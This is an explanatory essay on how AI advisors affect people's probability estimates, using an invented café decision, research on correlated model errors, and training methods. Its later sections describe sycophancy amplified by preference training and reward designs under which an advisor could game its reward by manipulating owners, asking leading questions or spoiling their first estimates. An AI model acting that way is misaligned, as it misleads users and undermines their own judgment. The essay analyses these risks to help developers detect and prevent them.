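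Other experiments suggest that disagreeing with an AI can expose radiologists to more blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, in which radiologists seemed more culpable if they missed an abnormality that an AI had detected. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, thinks this could be worse for them than missing it with no AI involved. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates. Mock jurors were also less likely to find a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan twice rather than once before making the same mistake (53% compared with nearly 75%).

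These are all judgments about imagined cases, not court rulings. But people who expect to be judged this way have a motive to go along with the AI, and that can change a decision even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose a manager at a café chain faces the owner's choice. After hearing the AI's estimate of 0.25, she settles on 0.5 because of what she knows about the site. The chain's threshold is 1/3, so she should open. But if she overrules the AI and the café fails, taking the blame would hurt her as much as a further loss of 150,000 would hurt the chain. This raises her own threshold to 250,000/450,000, or 0.56, so she doesn't open. The chain could remove much of this pressure by judging her on the reasons she wrote down beforehand.

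### Catching a mistake before the decision

Suppose the owner types in a rent of 36,000 a year and the AI takes it as 36,000 a month. If the AI replies "don't open", the owner has no sign of the mistake, because a correct reading of the rent might have led to the same advice. If it replies that the chance of success is 0.02, because the rent would use up the takings, an owner who has just said 0.6 will see that something is badly wrong and quickly find the mistake. A smaller mistake that moved the estimate from 0.25 to 0.2 wouldn't be noticeable from the number alone, so the owner would catch it only by reading the reasons.

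The mistake may also be the owner's. Perhaps the owner chose 0.6 because the street looked busy, but only ever visited on market days. An advisor that simply calculates with the 0.6 makes this error look better founded than it is. A good interviewer might ask when the owner had visited, but would have to think of that question. If the advisor gives its own estimate of 0.25, the difference shows that something needs explaining, even if nobody has thought to ask about market days. This is a serious advantage of supplying a number, and an advisor that only asks questions lacks it.

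Two numbers that agree can still both be wrong. If neither the owner nor the AI knows that the council will dig up the street next year, nothing prompts them to look. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two checkers will accept the same false claim. If they do so separately at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

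rate at which both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, then 0.5% of false claims get past both when their errors are independent, and 5% do when their errors overlap as much as possible. An owner who asks a second AI to check the first can't tell which of these applies.

Gorbett and colleagues also test a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After a correction for models' tendency to say yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. The owner could try this by asking for the chance that the café succeeds and, in a fresh conversation, the chance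 that it fails. Answers of 0.25 and 0.6 can't both be right, because the two chances should add up to 1. But an AI that answers 0.25 and 0.75 passes the test even if the true chance of success is 0.5.

### Keeping a log

Other mistakes can be found only after the outcome is known, and only if someone wrote down what they expected. A useful log includes the exact question and the date it will be settled; the owner's number and reasons; the AI's version, number, and assumptions; the final number; the decision; and the outcome. The owner's entry has to come before the AI's.

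Nobody opens enough cafés to fill such a log, but a business involves many smaller uncertainties. Here are five invented entries:

| Event | Owner | AI | Final | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New oven arrives by 1 March | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | No |
| Manager stays until September | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| December takings beat last year's | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| Council grants the pavement licence | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
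| Milk supplier raises prices by 5% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.228** | **0.134** | **0.176** | |

The AI has the best score. Listening to it improved the owner's forecasts, but copying its numbers would have improved them more. The individual forecasts are more useful than the total scores. The owner was right to ignore the AI about the manager, whom the owner knows well. The owner's worst forecast was about a delivery date, where considering how often suppliers are late would have helped. If that pattern continued, the owner would have reason to trust the AI on suppliers and their own judgment on staff.

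Five entries can't establish such a pattern, though, because a single outcome can change who looks like the better forecaster. If the oven had arrived on time, the owner's score would have been 0.108, better than the AI's 0.134.

How long a log needs to be depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. Suppose the AI and the owner forecast a long series of unconnected cafés, each with a 0.25 chance of succeeding, and the AI says 0.25 for each while the owner says 0.6. The owner's squared error is about 0.30 higher than the AI's for each café that fails and about 0.40 lower for each that succeeds. The AI's average advantage is the square of the gap between the forecasts, 0.35² or about 0.12, but single results vary so much that the log needs about 48 cafés for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. It would need about 150 if the owner had said 0.45, and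 nearly 600 if the owner had said 0.35.

Checking someone's calibration also takes many forecasts. If they are well calibrated, about 14 of 20 events they give a 70% chance should happen, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. Medical studies need large samples for the same reason. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, calculated that they would need 688 procedures without AI and 688 with it to detect a rise from 30% to 35% in how often doctors found a polyp.

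A personal forecast log can reveal gross errors within a few dozen entries, such as extreme overoptimism about everything, but it won't show which of two decent forecasters is better. A company that pools logs from thousands of users could find that out in weeks, as long as people report their failures as readily as their successes.

Even a large log can't show whether a café would have succeeded if the owner followed the AI's advice to stay put and never opened it. An AI that is too pessimistic about cafés could therefore go uncorrected for years. This is a reason to log events that will resolve even if the owner stays put, such as whether a competitor who takes the same site is still there in two years.

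People don't reliably learn from outcomes just by watching them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each result immediately, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

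A simple tally would have shown that the labels were wrong. At those rates, a typical doctor would have seen 19 of about 27 treated patients recover in the first group and 12 of about 17 in the second, or roughly 70% in both. In a second experiment the drug didn't work at all, and the doctors didn't notice that either. A doctor who gives a drug to almost everyone sees few untreated patients to compare with, much as an owner who always follows the AI rarely sees what happens without its advice.

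### Whether people lose the skill

A log works as a check only while the people whose estimates it records can still make sensible ones on their own. The best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The share of procedures without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

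The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes could have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each examination lasted, so they couldn't check the first possibility. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

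Another of their figures also suggests that loss of skill isn't the whole explanation. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. Loss of skill could explain that drop only if it outweighed the AI's help. A change in patients or workload would be a simpler explanation.

Pedersen and colleagues ran a better-designed test in Norway, following 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of an AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it, so neither change made much difference. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then to 36.3% without it, which after adjustment was no better or worse than their starting rate. The trial can't rule out a small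 loss among the experienced doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Still, the results make a fall as large as the Polish one look less typical.

AI may even be able to teach. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later procedures, although the study compared only six people.

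Spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from judging a café's prospects. A doctor still looks at the picture when an AI highlights a growth, but someone who reads off the AI's 0.25 may not think about the café at all. No study has followed people's probability judgments through months of AI advice. For a loan officer who assesses cafés every week, the log would be a simple safeguard, because the officer practises by giving a number before the AI does. The Brier scores will show whether the officer's numbers get worse over the years.

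### When everyone makes the same mistake

If 100 owners each estimate their own café's chances of success, some will be too hopeful and others too gloomy, so their errors will partly cancel across the town. If all 100 rely on the same AI, an error in it shifts all their estimates in the same direction.

Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of s around the right figure, and the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of n estimates contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², all divided by n², which simplifies to

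s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

With s = 0.1 and 100 independent estimates, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01. With r = 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.078, and adding more estimates barely helps because it cannot fall below s√r, or 0.077. Averaging those 100 estimates reduces error no more than averaging two independent ones would. For 100 owners with the café's stakes, a typical error of 0.078 in the average misstates the total value of opening by about 2.3 million, compared with 300,000 if the errors were independent.

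How large r is for AI models depends on the task and the measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. That 60% is a rate of agreement, not a correlation. A test in which models rated job applicants gives a closer match to r. The gaps between the models' ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. More accurate models had more similar errors.

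Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview their top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.77 between three older models on 568 questions. This probably overstates how much the models share, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 0.4 and 0.6 to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, although they never agree. The job ratings have a milder version of this problem, since any quirk in the human's rating affects both models' errors.

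Newer measurements still find considerable overlap between models' forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' probabilities for football matches had an average correlation of 0.94, and averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.005 over a typical model. The high correlation leaves little for averaging to add, though it isn't itself a fault, since good forecasters should largely agree. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best mix of five forecasts from several models on 113 questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but dropping it hurt the mix most because its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable.

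Gorbett and colleagues found in November 2026 that asking a model from another company gives an owner only limited protection against a shared error. Using probes that read models' internal activity, they measured an error correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. A majority vote isn't a dependable remedy either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions.

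It is less clear that these errors have spread to people. Spiro found no sign that Metaculus forecasts moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's launch, beyond a general move towards the truth. The test could easily have missed a small effect, though, and Metaculus forecasters are more skilled than most users. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study in which trading in hard-to-assess firms became more one-sided after the launch, as one would expect if investors were relying on the same models.

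This gives society, but not an individual owner, a reason to want people's own estimates. If the AI's typical error is 0.1 and the owner's is 0.2, the owner does better with the AI's number, however many others use it. The group isn't always better off with independent judgment either. Suppose the owners' errors of 0.2 are correlated at 0.2 because they have all read the same optimistic articles about cafés. The average of 100 such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.091, worse than the 0.078 from the AI. Including each owner's private information, such as a cheap lease or a doubtful manager, would make the estimates both more accurate and less alike.

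A shared error is also easier to fix once found. If the company finds from pooled logs that its AI's estimates for second cafés run ten points too high, it can correct them for every user at once. Nobody can do that for 100 owners who are each wrong for their own reasons. But outcomes take years, and finding the error sooner depends on users noticing that the AI's number seems off compared with their own, which they can't do if they no longer form one.

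## How training could favour asking or answering

Whether an AI advisor asks for the user's probability or gives its own depends largely on its training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and small adjustments to the model make high-scoring replies more likely. If replies that open with a question score lower than replies that open with an answer, the model learns to answer, even if nobody wrote a rule about asking.

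### What raters reward

Companies commonly train chatbots on people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a rater sees two replies to an owner who is thinking about opening a second café. One asks what chance of success the owner would give it, and why. The other calls the location excellent and lists five steps to take next. The question can help only after the owner answers it, which the rater never sees. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why chatbots tend to guess what an ambiguous request means. Raters who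 judge one reply at a time may prefer a complete answer, even a presumptuous one. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also blame training that rewards each reply separately. In their tests, GPT-4o asked for clarification on only about 15% of ambiguous questions, though newer models may ask more often.

Raters may also favour replies that agree with the user. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a reward model can pick up the rule that agreement is good from such choices, and further training can then amplify it. The effect can be large. Suppose raters choose an encouraging reply over an accurate one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. In the standard mathematical account of RLHF, full training multiplies the chatbot's own odds of writing the encouraging reply by

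1.5^(1/β),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 58. A chatbot that began by writing the two replies equally often would end up writing the encouraging one 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of that, but a mild preference among raters can still become a strong habit.

If 60% of raters preferred the accurate reply, training would favour accuracy by the same arithmetic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a result by Shapira and Benade that the direction in which preference training pushes a model depends on the bias in the comparisons. A company could therefore reduce the problem by choosing raters who know how second cafés fare, or by giving raters that information.

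### Telling the owner what they hope to hear

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews recent evidence, including an analysis of Anthropic's preference data which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. It also covers a comparison of 17 models, which found that alignment tuning, the stage that includes preference training, increased sycophancy, while greater size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it.

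Another study in that review measured how far models protect a user's "face", meaning the image that people want to have of themselves. Eleven models did so 45 percentage points more than human advisers, on average. In 48% of the moral conflicts tested, the models affirmed whichever side the user took. Such a model could also affirm the hopes of an owner who has wanted a second café for twenty years.

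People seem to like this treatment. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Those given a sycophantic AI rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, but were less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person less often. An advisor that flattered the café owner might similarly say little about the competitor across the road.

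Companies have some reason to resist. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites an account in which OpenAI attributes lapses in its models' behaviour to giving short-term preferences too much weight in training.

Sycophancy also complicates the advice to ask users first. One of the studies reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that a simple statement of the user's opinion reliably triggers sycophancy, while a claim to be an expert has almost no effect. An owner who says "I'd give it 0.6" has stated an opinion, so asking first may bias the AI's forecast towards 0.6, even though it prevents the AI's 0.25 from influencing the owner. This is another reason for the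 AI to make its forecast in a separate conversation that contains only the facts.

Developers can test for the problem by giving a model the same facts three times. The owner says 0.6 in one version, says 0.2 in another and gives no number in the third. A model that has to forecast from the facts alone should give the same answer each time. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends varying the user's position this way and measuring agreement separately from correctness and calibration. The studies of sycophancy above deal with opinions and personal conflicts, so they don't show how far an owner's stated 0.6 would move a model's estimate of 0.25.

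### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Developers can also reward a forecast according to what happens. If the model gives a probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

−(p − y)²,

which is the Brier score for one forecast with a minus sign in front, so honest forecasts still do best on average. If the café fails, 0.25 earns −0.0625 and a flattering 0.6 earns −0.36, however much the owner enjoyed hearing it.

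Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used this reward to train a fairly small model. Its training questions were 10,000 from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 that a program had generated, each with news headlines from before the forecast date. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would simply have remembered the answer. The researchers then tested it on 1,265 later questions:

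| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The trained model (seven runs combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made the model more accurate than o1, a much larger system, but still much less accurate than the market. Both models are now old, so the improvement from training matters more here than the ranking.

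One version of the training also made the model's forecasts too extreme. 39.3% of them were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, which was unlikely but possible.

Turtel and colleagues blame extreme forecasts on the way the standard training method scales rewards. The method samples several forecasts for each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model samples forecasts of 0 and 0.1. Nine times in ten the event doesn't happen, and the forecast of 0 gets a reward 0.01 higher. One time in ten it does happen, and the forecast of 0.1 gets a reward 0.19 higher. The correct forecast of 0.1 therefore scores better on average.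 But dividing by the spread makes every win the same size, so training favours 0, which wins nine times in ten. When the researchers removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or mixed English and Chinese, so they added penalties for that. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping training early, and warns that extreme forecasts probably mean the model isn't searching and reasoning properly.

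Even an accurate forecast may rest on bad reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a model on one outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. If the café fails, the reward strengthens whatever reasoning led the model to predict a low chance of success, whether it concerned the rent or the colour of the sign. Only a large number of cases can separate good reasoning from bad.

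### Whether an accurate advisor would ask

A reward for accuracy gives an advisor a reason to ask for facts, provided that its training includes conversations. Take the earlier example in which half of the owners have a good manager ready and succeed half the time, while the other half succeed a tenth of the time. An advisor that doesn't ask about the manager can do no better than 0.30 for everyone, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. An advisor that asks can answer 0.5 or 0.1, and its expected score is

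½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.17.

Training would encourage the advisor to ask the question, because it is worth 0.04. It would also encourage the advisor to ask for the owner's 0.6, but only if that number improved the advisor's own forecast. The reward would not depend on whether the owner had thought about the question or whether the analysis rested on the owner's belief. An advisor trained this way might interview the owner thoroughly and then use its own number instead of the owner's.

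The main experiments gave models no user to ask. Turtel and colleagues' model received its headlines in a fixed prompt and never had to look for information. *FutureWorld* (2026) lets a model search for evidence on questions that are still open and rewards it once the answers are known. Users, unlike search engines, can tire of questions and have feelings about the subject, so a model trained on searches could still be a poor interviewer.

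### Confidence in an answer

Many reasoning models learn from a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wild guess then costs no more than admitting ignorance, and sometimes earns a point. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a small model state its confidence, q, along with each answer, and gave it the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. The best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by choosing a deliberately wrong answer that it can be certain about.

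That protection depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, another common rule, also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with an even chance of being correct would earn −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The model would therefore learn to give absurd answers and state zero confidence in them.

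On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the new reward reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the simpler reward). On unfamiliar kinds of question, it reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21. These results measure confidence in answers that someone can check immediately, which is different from estimating the chance that a café succeeds. But the 0.25 estimate depends on facts such as typical rents, and an advisor trained this way could say which of those facts it was unsure about.

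### Rewarding a question for what it leads to

A developer who wants an advisor to ask good questions can let the conversation continue before scoring the advisor's response. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this with short, ambiguous factual questions, such as one about "football". A model proposed either an answer or a clarifying question, and simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, replied to the clarifying question. The method favoured whichever response led the most users to the answer they wanted. In a tie it favoured the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

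Three small models scored 4 to 5% higher on F1 when trained this way than with standard preference training. F1 is higher when a model gives more of the right answers and fewer wrong ones. Separately, models trained this way to choose between asking and answering made that choice 3% more accurately than models trained by existing methods.

CollabLLM extends the idea to longer tasks. For each possible reply, the program simulates the next few turns with a language model playing the user, and scores the whole conversation:

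reward = success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity.

Another language model gives the rating. In one example, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. When the rating covered only the immediate reply, a reply that guessed at the details scored higher than one that asked about them, but the resulting program was wrong. When the rating also took in the next two or three turns, the reply that asked first scored much higher.

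Wu and colleagues report that their CollabLLM models did 18.5% better than the best comparison models in simulated editing, coding and mathematics tasks. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Instructing the original model to be proactive worked less well than CollabLLM, and another participant said the instructed model kept asking the same questions.

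CollabLLM still asked needless questions after training. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it also failed to answer 28% of clear questions directly, up from 10%.

Both methods elicit what the user means, wants or has left out, but not the user's probabilities. This difference matters for training because a simulated user can confirm that "football" meant soccer, whereas nobody can look up an owner's true degree of belief. The two teams have shown that models can learn when a question is useful, but not that they can learn to conduct the interviews that decision analysts use.

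### Teaching a model to keep its belief

An advisor that has asked the right questions still has to use the answers properly. In their October 2026 paper on coherent decision-making, Yamin and colleagues tried to train six small models to do this. They first asked each model five times for a probability based on the evidence alone and averaged the results. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence, told it how bad each of the two possible errors would be, and asked for a probability and a decision.

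The costs shouldn't affect the probability, but mentioning them shifted the untrained models' estimates by 0.10 to 0.27, after allowing for chance variation. An AI with this fault might lower the café's probability from 0.25 to 0.1 after being told that failure would cost 100,000.

The training used worked examples instead of rewards. Each example paired the model's own earlier probability with the decision that followed from it. With short answers, the shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. When the examples also spelled out the calculation, three of the models contradicted their own probabilities in fewer than 2% of decisions on problems in a familiar form. The training carried over less well to new ways of presenting the payoffs, where some models did worse than their untrained versions had when prompted to reason step by step.

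Yamin and colleagues also trained the models to decline to decide when the costs were missing. Models that had to check for gaps and make the decision in one reply became worse at deciding. The best design used two models, one to check that the problem was complete and another to solve it. This design handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly for five of the six base models.

This is closer than the clarification studies to what the café owner needs, because an advisor that notices a missing cost can ask about it. However, the models only identified the gap, and the paper leaves training them to fill it to later work. The training also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that gave every café a probability of 0.25 and always advised accordingly would pass.

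Most importantly, the models learned to keep their own belief rather than the user's. A developer could adapt the method by writing examples in which the user gives a probability of 0.6 and the correct reply calculates +80,000 from it, showing the model's own estimate of 0.25 separately if it gives one. This would directly train a model not to replace the user's probability with its own without saying so, but it is only a proposal.

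### Four rewards for one café

Suppose the AI asks three questions and the owner gives a probability of 0.6. The owner then sees the AI's estimate of 0.25, settles on 0.46 and opens the café. A developer could reward the AI for its own accuracy, for the accuracy of the owner's final estimate, for how much the owner's Brier score improved, or for the number of questions it asked, at 0.05 per question.

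| Reward | Café fails | Café succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| Owner's final accuracy | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Owner's improvement | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Questions asked | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The improvement of 0.15 is the fall in the owner's Brier score when the café fails, from 0.36 to 0.21.

Rewarding the AI's own accuracy does nothing for an owner who ignores or never sees the estimate. Rewarding improvement looks better, because it pays the AI only if the owner ends up with a better number. If r is the right probability for this café, the average reward for moving the owner from 0.6 to a final estimate f is

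(0.6 − r)² − (f − r)².

If r is 0.25, the AI's average reward is 0.08 for moving the owner's probability to 0.46 and 0.12 for moving it all the way to 0.25. The reward doesn't depend on how the AI does this. One advisor might explain how comparable cafés have fared and ask what makes this one different. Another might say that only a fool would open and that the owner's family would never forgive them. If both owners settle on 0.46, both advisors get the same reward, so training will favour whichever approach moves people further.

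The reward only weakly penalises the AI for persuading the owner towards a wrong number. If the owner's private information makes 0.6 the right probability, moving them to 0.46 lowers the AI's reward by 0.02 on average. The change in a single case varies between +0.15 and −0.13, so it would take many similar cases for such a small average loss to be detectable in training.

An advisor can also earn more by making the owner's first estimate worse. For example, it might open with "What excites you most about the new café?", leading the owner to say 0.8 instead of 0.6. If the owner's final estimate is 0.46 and the café fails, the advisor earns 0.43, nearly three times what it would have earned had the owner first said 0.6, but the owner is no better off. Rewarding the owner's final accuracy removes this incentive but leaves the incentive to persuade.

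If a café that never opens scores zero, an advisor that talks every owner out of opening gets the highest possible reward, because the rewards for accuracy are penalties for error and never rise above zero. Developers would have to exclude conversations about cafés that never opened from the training, or score forecasts of events whose outcomes will be known whatever the owner decides.

A reward for asking questions doesn't depend on the outcome, so ten questions about paint would earn 0.50. It also rewards leading questions, such as "How would you tell your children that you'd lost the house?", which can lower the owner's estimate as effectively as an argument.

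### Proposed checks

Developers could test for these faults in several ways. The checks below are proposals, not established practice.

To stop an advisor from spoiling the first estimate, a separate program could ask for it in fixed wording before the advisor says anything.

Researchers could test for persuasion by asking volunteers about past cafés whose results are on record. The advisor would get accurate facts in some cases and faulty ones in others, without being told which. If volunteers give its estimates a weight of 0.5 in both, the advisor is moving people whether or not it is right. A weight of 0.5 when the facts are accurate and 0.1 when they are faulty would suggest that people can tell good advice from bad, perhaps because the advisor explains its reasoning well enough for them to spot the faults. Developers could then reward the difference between the two weights instead of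 the total movement.

To discourage pointless questions, developers could reward the advisor for each question according to how much the answer might improve the decision. Without knowing about the manager, the advisor should put the chance of success at 0.30 and recommend staying put, which is worth 0. If it asks, in half of cases it finds that the chance is 0.5 and opening is worth 50,000, so the question is worth 25,000 on average. A question about paint is worth nothing. A small penalty for taking the owner's time would then discourage all but the useful questions. This only works if the advisor's probabilities for each answer are reasonable, so somebody would have to check them against results.

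To test for leading questions, researchers could randomly assign owners to two wordings of the same question, one about success and one about failure, and check whether the average answers are consistent. They could also train the advisor to interview simulated users. Each simulated user would have a hidden probability, say 0.6, and reveal it only through choices between bets, as people do with the analysts' probability wheel. If the advisor recorded a belief of b, its reward would be −(b − 0.6)². Because this reward depends only on recovering the user's probability, it wouldn't favour pushing the user towards the advisor's own forecast. But simulated users may not anchor, get tired or think wishfully as people do, so an advisor that did well in simulation would still need to be tested with people.

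### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announced a version of the Model Spec built around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is honesty, including honesty about the model's uncertainty.

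The passage closest to the café problem is in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to this passage, a model that optimises for immediate approval fails to use its abilities where people most need them, but a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should raise information and consequences the user may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the AI should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it.

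That passage concerns users' aims rather than their beliefs, so it doesn't directly forbid an AI from replacing the owner's 0.6 with its own 0.25. Doing so secretly would fit badly with the passage, though. An AI could easily comply either by asking for the owner's probability first, or by showing and explaining its 0.25 and then calculating with whichever probability the owner chose. The previous year's version (OpenAI, 2025) mentioned clarifying questions as a way to avoid pursuing the wrong goal, which also concerns the user's aims.

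*Claude's Constitution* asks Anthropic's models to be calibrated about their confidence, to avoid flattery, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. These aims support giving an honest 0.25 and leaving the choice to the owner, but they don't settle who should give a number first.

Such documents describe how developers intend a model to behave. Anthropic writes that its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, but that Claude may not always live up to it. In practice, any reward that favours pleasing answers can weaken the effect of a statement about autonomy.

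### Measuring support for the user's agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether models behave as such documents prescribe. It uses language models to simulate users' requests and to grade the replies on six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. The tested models showed low to moderate support for these behaviours overall, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models showed the most support overall but the least on one of the six, not manipulating the user's values. The results suggest that greater ability and better instruction-following don't consistently improve these behaviours, so developers probably have to train for them deliberately.

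The six behaviours don't include asking the user for a probability or keeping the user's number in the analysis. A model could ask a good clarifying question about the café's location, say politely that the decision is the owner's, and still calculate with 0.25 instead of the owner's 0.6. A simple test for this would state a probability, ask for the expected value, and check which number the model used.

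In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that it might be disempowering people. These signs included confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them, passing definitive moral judgment on someone the user knew, and writing personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were much more common in personal matters such as relationships, and the potential for disempowerment grew over time.

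An owner asking about a café doesn't fit clearly into those categories, and the study measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that what people like in the short term may conflict with what empowers them in the long term. A company that used those ratings as a reward would risk training its models to produce more conversations with that potential.
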